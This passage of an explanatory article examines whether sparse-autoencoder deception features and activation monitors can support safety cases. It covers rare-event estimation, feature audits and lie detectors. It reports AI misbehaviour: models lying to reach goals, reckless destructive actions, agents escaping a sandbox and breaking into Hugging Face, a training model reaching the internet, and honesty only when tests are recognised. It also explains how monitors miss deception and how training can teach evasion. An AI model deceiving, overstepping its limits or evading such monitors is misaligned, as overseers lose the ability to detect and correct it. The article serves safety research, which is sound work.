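2. At each matrix multiplication, the method updates the cumulants exactly. If the activations have averages $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then multiplying by $W$ gives averages $W\mu$ and covariances $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. Higher orders follow the same pattern.
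3. At each activation function, the method approximates. It replaces the function with the first few terms of a series of polynomials, chosen to fit best where the values are most likely to fall, and works out the new cumulants from the old ones.
4. After the last layer, the average is the estimate.

In step 3, for example, if the input to a ReLU neuron has mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean about 0.40 and variance about 0.34. If two such inputs have covariance 0.1, the first term of the series gives an output covariance of 0.025, while the exact value for Gaussian inputs is 0.0258. The omitted terms shrink quickly when covariances are small, but not when both inputs belong to the same neuron, so the method treats variances separately.

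In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, uncoordinated contributions, so their sum is nearly Gaussian and its higher cumulants are small. Under the same conditions, it is reasonable to presume that the 100 shifts are independent.

Greater accuracy requires higher-order cumulants, which take a lot of computation. A layer with 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 65,000 covariances and about 17 million third-order cumulants, although many of these are duplicates. ARC's researchers found a compact way to store the highest order, which reduces the computation by a factor of about the layer's width.

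### Results for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which ARC published in May 2026, proves that an alternative to sampling can be faster. For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The paper's basic method matches this, and its compact version takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ faster.

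The theorem applies to networks with Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian weights, and a fixed number of layers as the width grows. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers expect to be able to extend the proof. The factor of $n$ applies only to fairly precise estimates, where $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. The error is averaged over random networks, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular one.

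The researchers tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples to measure each true average. The table shows results for width 256, with both methods allowed the same amount of arithmetic.

| Hidden layers | Squared error of the compact versions |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases over 100 |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

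Depth is the main weakness. The researchers conjecture that the error grows as $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $K$ is the highest order of cumulant, and their measurements roughly agree. With $K = 3$, doubling the depth would make the error eight times as large, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The advantage over sampling was also generally smaller when measured in running time than in arithmetic operations, which the researchers attribute to inefficient code.

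In a further experiment on rare events, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the network outputs 1 when a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. An SAE monitor also compares a weighted sum with a fixed number. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, and the method tracked cumulants up to third order, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

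Plain sampling with about 5,700 draws becomes unreliable when the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. At 1 in 570,000, 99 out of 100 such samples contain no event and give an estimate of zero, while the other gives an estimate 100 times too high. The typical (root mean square) error is ten times the true probability, so it would be better to guess zero every time. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 percent at this probability. It was more accurate than every alternative until the probability fell to roughly 1 in 50 million. For events much rarer than that, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

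One alternative was to estimate the average and variance of the last value from samples, then fit a bell curve. This did worse because it ignores skewness, which third-order cumulants capture. Even slight skewness greatly changes the probability in the tail. The bell curve put the deception monitor's miss rate at about 3 in 10 million. If the reading had a skewness of only −0.1, the first correction for it would roughly triple that estimate. The corrections grow with distance from the average, so a few cumulants are not enough far into the tail.

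ARC aims to train models against such estimates, so that training can make a harmful event less likely without sampling it. As a first trial, the researchers trained a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, using only calculated estimates of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the method may work less well once the weights stop being random.

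### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest on random networks with the contest host AIcrowd. Entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate its average outputs within a computing budget, using any method. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely.

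The published entries from the first phase do not support this. That phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, a depth at which ARC's results give reason to expect trouble. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that runs a fixed, very evenly spread set of inputs through each network. Its squared error was 2.7 times lower than that of the contest's random-sampling reference, and its contest score, which also rewards using less computation, was 4.2 times better. The method still relies on sampling, and it assumes that the inputs it skips resemble the ones it runs.

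jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey by a participant, written with help from a language model, found structured samples of this kind behind most of the leading entries that had published their methods. One team improved cumulant propagation considerably, cutting its error by 77 percent compared with ARC's third-order version. In the same test, the improved method still had 7.94 times the error of the evenly spread sample.

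The highest-scoring entry left on the public board had about one-eighteenth the squared error of random sampling, but its method was unpublished. The survey also reports that AIcrowd had closed the first phase by 18 August without announcing results on held-out networks, and neither organiser appears to have named winners by early October.

Width may matter as much as the choice of method. In a comparison by jamesrahenry, a simple analytic method did about as well as plain sampling at the first phase's dimensions. At a width of 64 it lost its advantage before 24 layers, but at a width of 1,024 it kept it to at least 48. The second phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, with submissions due by 17 October 2026. Those dimensions should suit cumulant propagation better. But both phases concern average outputs,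 and a method can estimate averages best and still be useless for an event that its sample never contains.

### From random networks to a learned feature

Cumulant propagation assumes that a network's thousands of small contributions are uncoordinated, as they are when the weights are random. This assumption fails for a deception feature in a trained network, because training coordinates the contributions. Higher cumulants can then become at least as large as lower ones.

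ARC met this problem in a very simple case, a network with one wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. It does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work there. Its partial solution is an explanation that includes tables of coefficients describing the trained function as a polynomial. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to calculate the answer from these tables by brute force. When ARC described this work in 2025, it was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

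The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also studied trained networks in its max-of-k estimate and its *AlgZoo* explanations, but these networks are tiny, and people had to work out much of their structure by hand. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* cites Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used averages and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. None of this work covers anything close to a language model. ARC describes its plan as a bet that methods for random networks can be adapted step by step as training proceeds, and AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

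Another difficulty is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of real text. One workaround is to treat a generative model, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs, as the first part of the network. The estimate then applies to the generated text, so it can be wrong for real text if the two differ.

Another way is to learn the distribution from samples and use mechanistic reasoning only for the model. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. A developer can estimate the centre from $T$ samples, then calculate the network's average output over the whole curve. The squared error still shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but it is smaller than the error from running the $T$ samples through the network. This works because the centre is the only unknown. A sample of real text may not contain the unusual combination that makes a monitor fail, and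 a fitted distribution would include that combination only if its assumptions happened to allow for it.

An SAE encoder adds only a matrix multiplication and a threshold, which cumulant propagation can handle in principle. But SAE training picks out directions along which activity is rare and strong, so the distribution of that activity is very far from Gaussian. If a concept is present on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength, its strength across all tokens has a skewness of about 32. A skewness of 0.1 was already enough to triple the monitor's estimate. A developer can assume that deception is present and calculate only what the other features do, but most of those are rare too.

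Leaving rare activity out of the calculation is risky too. jamesrahenry describes a contest entry that drops neurons that seldom fired in a trial run. Raising the cut-off to eight firings hardly changed the error, but raising it to 16 doubled the error. If rarely firing neurons can matter that much in a random network, an estimate for a trained network probably cannot ignore features just because they are seldom active.

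The language model beneath the dictionary is also a transformer, not an MLP. Its attention layers multiply activations together, and it applies the same weights at every position in the text. ARC lists random transformers as an open problem. It expects networks that repeatedly reuse their weights to be much harder than MLPs, because interesting structure can arise in them even when the weights are random.

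### Hidden structure and watching training

A network might contain structure that nobody can find. For example, if someone had cryptographically scrambled its weights, a deception mechanism could operate without any feature in the dictionary marking it, and no amount of analysis would show that the features only appeared independent.

ARC's reply is to build the explanation alongside training, which has its own version of the matching sampling principle. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the training data. It builds $\pi$ while training builds $\theta$, and takes at most a constant factor longer. If it took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

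The ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, also argues that an overseer may approve a dangerous plan because they lack a fact the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned that a certain compound improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. An overseer who didn't know this would approve a plan to use the compound. If the explanation included every fact the model learned, the estimated probability of catastrophe would account for the ozone damage. He thinks that extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, and that monitors that read a model's activations cannot be robust against an adversary unless someone has watched the training.

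If he is right, researchers usually start too late, because they train an SAE on a finished model, as Lieberum and colleagues did with Gemma 2. A developer who has only the final weights could not build the explanation without repeating the training or obtaining a full record of it.

Nobody has yet shown that watching training would work. ARC still doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of identifying structure, and the researcher says that continued failure to find good small examples would be a "huge red flag". ARC currently guesses that an explanation should be a compressed recipe for producing the weights. The random-network results don't test this guess, because independent random weights contain almost no structure to identify.

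### Explanations the estimator cannot check

The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator $\mathbb{G}$ to verify the explanation $\pi$, so a false explanation may produce a badly wrong estimate.

ARC allows this because an explanation can be correct without having a short proof. Suppose a training algorithm tries a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. The extreme value comes from the selection, not from any structure in the chosen weights. An explaining algorithm with access to the selection process can include this fact in its explanation, but it can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the explanation without checking it. ARC considered a version with explanations that the estimator can check, but it would have to allow extra time in proportion to the size of the network. For a million parameters, the calculation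 could take a million times as long, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

In the version that monitors training, trust in the estimate would come from a theorem showing that the explaining algorithm produces good explanations on average over the random choices in training. Such a theorem would reduce the need to check each explanation, but none exists for a realistic network. Because the guarantee would hold only on average, a particular training run could still produce a bad explanation.

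An outside auditor who receives the weights, an explanation and an estimated failure probability of one in a billion cannot easily tell whether the explanation leaves out unfavourable facts, as it would if it mentioned only the features that push the deception monitor's reading up. The auditor could repeat the training and regenerate the explanation, if the developer kept the random choices and can afford the cost. The auditor could also compare the estimator's answers with samples for events common enough to measure. This comparison would catch a generally poor explanation, but not one that is accurate about common behaviour and leaves out the mechanism behind the rare failure.

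## From a claim about a feature to a safety claim about a model

Suppose a developer has a guarantee that the deception feature misses at most one deceptive input in a million, and the feature stays inactive after the model is deployed. The guarantee covers only one feature on one source of inputs. To conclude that the model is not deceiving anyone, which is a claim about the whole model, the developer needs four premises.

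| Premise | Kind of claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature tracks deception | Firing claim | Few misses on labelled examples of deception |
| The model cannot deceive without the feature | Completeness claim, which effect claims can partly test | Removing the feature stops the deception, and no other route exists |
| The tested inputs resemble those in use | Condition on the firing claim | Tests drawn from real use that the model cannot recognise as tests |
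| Nothing has since broken the link between feature and deception | Condition on all three kinds of claim | New tests after each change to the model or the dictionary |

The argument would be complete if the feature fired on every possible case of deception. No sample can show that it does, so the developer needs a reason to expect the feature to fire on untested cases. The premise that the model cannot deceive without the feature would provide one.

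Evidence that the feature fires *only* on deception doesn't help, because the argument infers the absence of deception from the feature not firing. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied reliably indicated Arabic when strongly active, yet it didn't fire on some Arabic text.

### Do deception features fire when models deceive?

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) put 38 language models in a scenario where lying helped them reach a goal. Models from every family lied. In the Llama and Gemma models for which SAEs were available, features that an automatic labeller had marked as deception rarely fired during the lies. Altering more than 100 deception-related features did not stop the models from lying.

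The quiet features are direct evidence against the tracking premise, at least for features chosen by their automatic labels. The failed interventions are harder to interpret. If the labels were wrong, altering those features is weak evidence about whether the models needed some other feature in order to lie. In a separate test on insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and plotted the SAE activations as a whole, and deceptive and compliant answers fell into different regions. The dictionary may therefore contain information about deception that isn't in any feature labelled "deception". DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

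The evidence is more favourable when the model lies on instruction. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's activations under instructions to answer truthfully and under instructions to deceive. At each layer, the researchers picked the two SAE features that differed most between the conditions. On a set of true and false claims, the layer 16 features were active almost exclusively under truthful instructions, and the layer 32 features were strongly active under deceptive ones. This supports the narrower claim that some features reliably separate the two kinds of instruction. It doesn't show that the same features would fire if the model lied without being told to. Picking the features that differ most also exaggerates how well they separate the conditions, unless new data confirm the separation.

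A general feature can also fail to fire on some of its own examples because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 as feature absorption. For example, a general deception feature might not fire on flattering lies because the dictionary has a separate feature for them.

### An audit of matched features

Researchers often count a concept as recovered if a decoder direction points almost the same way as the concept. But the decoder determines only what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when the feature fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether features that pass the geometric test also work.

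Bal, an independent researcher, built a toy model that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 represented features to the nearest decoder direction. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

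For every match, Bal presented the true feature alone 500 times and recorded how often the SAE feature fired. Bal also removed the SAE feature and divided the change in the true feature's output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 would mean that the removal affected all the outputs about equally. Finally, Bal forced the SAE feature on when the true feature was absent.

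The table gives results from a rerun with fixed random seeds. One SAE could use four features per input, which suited the data. The other used 13, a number chosen to make it a poor dictionary.

| | Four features per input | 13 features per input |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the SAE feature never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Median ratio when removing a recovered feature | 134 | 68 |

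So even in the good dictionary, two of the 22 recovered features would have been useless for monitoring. Their cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998.

The abstract gives a much higher figure, saying that up to 77 percent of features that pass the recovery test never fire. This figure comes from the first run of the poor dictionary, where 17 of 22 matched features never fired. But only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90, so the other 16 had not passed the test. The poor dictionary's recovery rate was also unstable, at about 11 percent in an earlier comparison over three seeds and 82 percent in the rerun with the same settings.

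Bal traces all five failures in the rerun to pairs of true features that point in opposite directions. The toy model stored features 1 and 8 this way, with a cosine of −0.9998. The SAE learned a single direction for both, and because its encoder passes only positive readings, that SAE feature fired every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. The matching rule ignored signs, so it counted both as recovered. A rule that took signs into account would have rejected all five matches, so the near-perfect cosines are less alarming than they look. But if a model stored honesty and deception as opposite ends of one direction, a rule that ignored signs could perfectly match a dictionary feature to "deception" even though that feature never fires when the model deceives.

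Bal then applied the tests to a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as beekeeping and cartography. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Bal estimated each one from eight sentences about the concept and eight sentences without it, and lowered the threshold for recovery to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts met this threshold, and for one of them the feature never fired. One in seven is compatible with any true rate between about 0.4 and 58 percent, so the result is almost no help in estimating how common the problem is.

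Removing the seven recovered features was also much less precise than in the toy model. The median effect on a concept's own words was only 1.6 times the effect on words for the other concepts. One SAE feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean that the dictionary has too few separate directions, or that 16 sentences give a poor estimate of a concept. Either problem could also explain why 76 concepts had no good match.

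### How a correct feature can have no effect

Let $g$ be the gradient of some output with respect to the activation vector, which measures how much the output changes when each entry changes slightly. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $f_i\,d_i$ from the activations, so for small changes

$$\text{change in output} \approx -f_i\,(g \cdot d_i).$$

The effect is zero if either factor is zero.

The activation $f_i$ is zero when the encoder does not select the feature. In Bal's opposite pairs, if feature 8 is present at strength 2, the encoder's reading for the shared direction is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Removing a feature whose activation is already 0 changes nothing. In a TopK dictionary, a feature with a positive reading can also be set to 0 because other features have larger readings.

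The product $g \cdot d_i$ is zero when the later layers do not use the direction. The feature may then fire exactly when it should without affecting the model's output. Larger interventions can also leave the output unchanged because another part of the network compensates for the missing feature.

Steering, which changes the output by adding to a direction, does not require $f_i$ to come from the encoder. When Bal pushed the shared direction towards its negative end, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. A developer could use this feature to steer the toy model but not to monitor it. Bal therefore recommends testing each feature for its intended use.

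A monitor can work without an effect claim, because a feature with no influence on the output could still be a reliable sign of deception. But a causal role gives some reason to expect the link between the feature and deception to last. If the deception depends on the feature, training that removes the feature should also remove the deception, whereas training could remove a mere by-product and leave the deception intact.

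### What the dictionary leaves out

The most obvious way for a model to deceive while the feature is inactive is through the reconstruction error, which the later layers of the real model still receive. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that leaving this error out in Llama-3-8B damaged predictions far more at early layers than near the end of the network. They also observe that late-layer features, translated into words, correspond more closely to the token the model is about to produce. The dictionary is therefore most faithful where its features are closest to the output, but a developer looking for deceptive intent might prefer an earlier layer.

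*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) studied deception in DistilGPT-2, a small model. SAEs trained on the full residual stream damaged the model's predictions so badly that the researchers switched to the output of two individual layers.

Good average reconstruction would not settle the question either, because an average can hide a failure on the rare tokens where deception occurs.

A more basic objection would remain even if the reconstruction were perfect. Many experiments support the claim that networks represent *some* concepts as directions. But to rule out deception by checking a list of features, a developer needs the much stronger claim that everything important in the computation has its own direction, with a meaning people can recognise.

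A safety claim about a model may not follow from a claim about its features, for several reasons. One is that a network might follow a rule without having any component that represents it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program could always move its knights legally because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves, even if no feature represents how knights move. Similarly, a model might mislead users because many separate tendencies favour pleasing answers, without any step of the computation representing an intention to deceive.

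Other variables may have a direction but no recognisable label. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, which might not correspond to anything in the input or output text. People who label features by looking at the text that activates them would have trouble recognising the counter.

A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features describe it. A larger dictionary may instead learn nine, one for each combination, and a large enough dictionary could learn a feature for each training example. The reconstruction would improve, but the features would obscure how the model combines colour and shape.

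Deception may still have a feature, but the developer has to show that it does, and the success of features for other concepts is weak evidence for that.

There is better evidence that dictionaries keep much of the available information about deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception detectors that use the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors that use SAE features from the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The SAE detectors did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets, but better on some tests in which the pressure to lie involved potential harm. At this layer, the SAE seems to have preserved most of the signal that a simple classifier can find. But these detectors combine many features, so their results don't support relying on any single feature. Since the raw activations worked about as well, a developer who only wants an alarm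 has little reason to use the SAE, unless seeing which features caused an alarm helps with investigating it.

### Lies on request and lies without prompting

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to instruct a model to lie, as *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* and *Cyclic Ablation* both do. If instructed lies differ internally from other lies, a monitor can pass any number of tests on instructed lies and still fail in use.

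*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures the difference for a lie detector that reads activations directly, without an SAE. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the probability that the detector scores a deceptive response higher than a truthful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was between 0.90 and 1.00 when an added instruction had told the model to lie, and between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model had lied without such an instruction. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9 percent of the spontaneous lies of a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 percent of those of a model with 70 billion.

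The researchers do not read this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Even if they are right, the premise that tests resemble use fails here. A developer who had certified this detector on instructed lies would have had a valid guarantee, but the detector would still have missed 91 to 98 percent of the other lies.

Testing also differs from use when a model recognises tests. If the model behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test, the developer's sample contains none of the deception that occurs in use.

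### Further training

A test result applies to one version of the model and one version of the dictionary. Retraining the SAE can change the feature, as Tajfar and Tajfar's experiments with different seeds showed, and retraining the model can change what the feature responds to. Bal recommends repeating the causal tests after every retraining and recording which model, dictionary and data each result covers.

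The risk is greater if the monitor influences training. Suppose the developer penalises the model whenever the deception feature fires. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by becoming honest or by deceiving without activating the feature. The work on lie detectors reduces one form of this risk by computing the detector's scores from the original model's activations instead of those of the model in training, so training cannot alter the representation that the detector uses. But the original model receives only the text, so its activations won't contain an intention that the trained model's answer doesn't show.

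### Features in laboratories' safety assessments

AI companies already use internal representations in safety work, mostly to find problems that people then investigate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, says the company "experimented with" SAE features and other interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This is a much weaker claim than a guarantee about the features.

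*White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The dictionary included features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used gradients to identify the causally important ones, which amounts to estimating the product $f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated process that sampled transcripts during the last stages of training and screened them with features for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and awareness of being evaluated.

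Safety conclusions usually rest on features that were active. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware" that these actions were transgressive. Such a finding depends on the features meaning roughly what their labels suggest. It doesn't require a complete dictionary, because a missing feature can hide a problem but can't undo the evidence from features that were active.

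OpenAI monitors its models' internal activity in a way that makes the absence of an alert more important. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers check the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. The classifiers do not necessarily use SAE features, but the same premises apply.

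In such a system, the investigators can correct the classifiers' false alarms, but they may never see a case that the classifiers miss. The whole system's miss rate is therefore at least as high as the first stage's, unless later stages also examine some activity that raised no alarm.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes two pieces of evidence that the new system works. OpenAI used the system to replay its records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them), more than 30 hours before the break-in. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing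 the alert three minutes later.

The September case is stronger evidence than the replay because nobody had designed the system around it, while the replay tests a system against the incident that prompted its expansion. Neither gives a miss rate, since nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Both also test the whole system, so they can't show how much the activation classifiers contributed.

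### What a safety case asks for

A developer can present such evidence in a safety case to justify training or releasing a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most capable AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

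The main claim, for example that a training run will not cause serious harm, breaks down into smaller claims that evidence can address. One might be that the monitors would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The feature's miss rate would be evidence for that smaller claim, and the four premises would be part of the argument connecting the miss rate to it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, with "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation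 or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

Several of the guidelines bear on the premises. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a newsletter post, lists their headings, which include alignment tests, backtesting, worst-case stress tests and an account of the remaining risk. Backtesting and stress tests check whether a monitor works beyond the examples used to build it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. Live monitoring should have high recall, meaning few misses. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning. Similarly, if a grader sees the deception feature,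 training could teach the model to evade monitors that rely on that feature.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so a safety case for releasing a model would need further evidence. The newsletter post describes them as far better than current practice, but expresses doubt that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. It also recommends counting an attempt at harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model strategically gave up. Attempts that caused no harm would then be useful for a feature monitor, as additional examples of deception that nobody requested.

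By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. The process requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Because OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It uses several layers of protection to depend less on any one of them. A feature monitor would have to be one of several safeguards in a safety case of this kind.

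### From the monitor's miss rate to undetected deception

Suppose the deception monitor has a certified miss rate of one in a million, and the model will answer 100 million requests. If the model deceives on one request in 10,000, it will give 10,000 deceptive answers, and the expected number that the monitor misses is 0.01.

That calculation takes all four premises for granted. Let $m$ be the certified miss rate, $b$ the share of deceptive answers that bypass the feature, and $s$ the share that differ from the tested kind and have a miss rate of $m_s$. The overall miss rate is

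$$M = (1 - b - s)\,m + s\,m_s + b.$$

Suppose 1 percent of deceptive answers bypass the feature. Another 2 percent are spontaneous lies of a kind missing from the test, and the monitor misses 91 percent of these, as the lie detector did with the smaller model. The expected number of undetected deceptions is then

$$10{,}000 \times (0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.91) = 282,$$

plus about 0.01 from the certified part. Improving the certified miss rate a thousandfold would still leave 282.

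The last round of training may also have broken the link completely. If the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the monitor now misses all 10,000 deceptions, that possibility alone adds 500 to the expected number missed. Samples from the earlier version of the model can't reduce this figure, but a quick new test could, because a monitor that had stopped working would fail it immediately.

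The miss rate also doesn't measure how often the model deceives. If the model deceived ten times as often, the same monitor would miss ten times as many deceptions. The developer can't determine the frequency from the alarms, because they count only the deception that the monitor catches. In the example, the developer would see about 9,700 true alarms, the same number as if the model had deceived only 9,700 times and the monitor had caught every case.

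The argument that the model is honest because the feature is inactive relies on the absence of alarms. An honest model with a working monitor would produce no alarms, but neither would a deceptive model with a broken monitor. Planting known examples of deception can show whether the monitor still responds to those examples, but not whether it responds to other kinds of deception.

Even a correct figure for undetected deception would not be the model's failure rate. Some deceptive answers do little harm, and a model can cause serious harm through an honest mistake. The amount of harm also depends on the other safeguards. If isolation blocks 99 percent of harmful actions and its failures are unrelated to the monitor's, it would reduce 282 potentially harmful cases to about three. But if the unusual behaviour that gets past the monitor also tends to get past the isolation, the number could be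 anywhere up to 282. In OpenAI's September incident, the isolation failed but the monitoring worked, which is encouraging, but one case can't show how often both would fail together.
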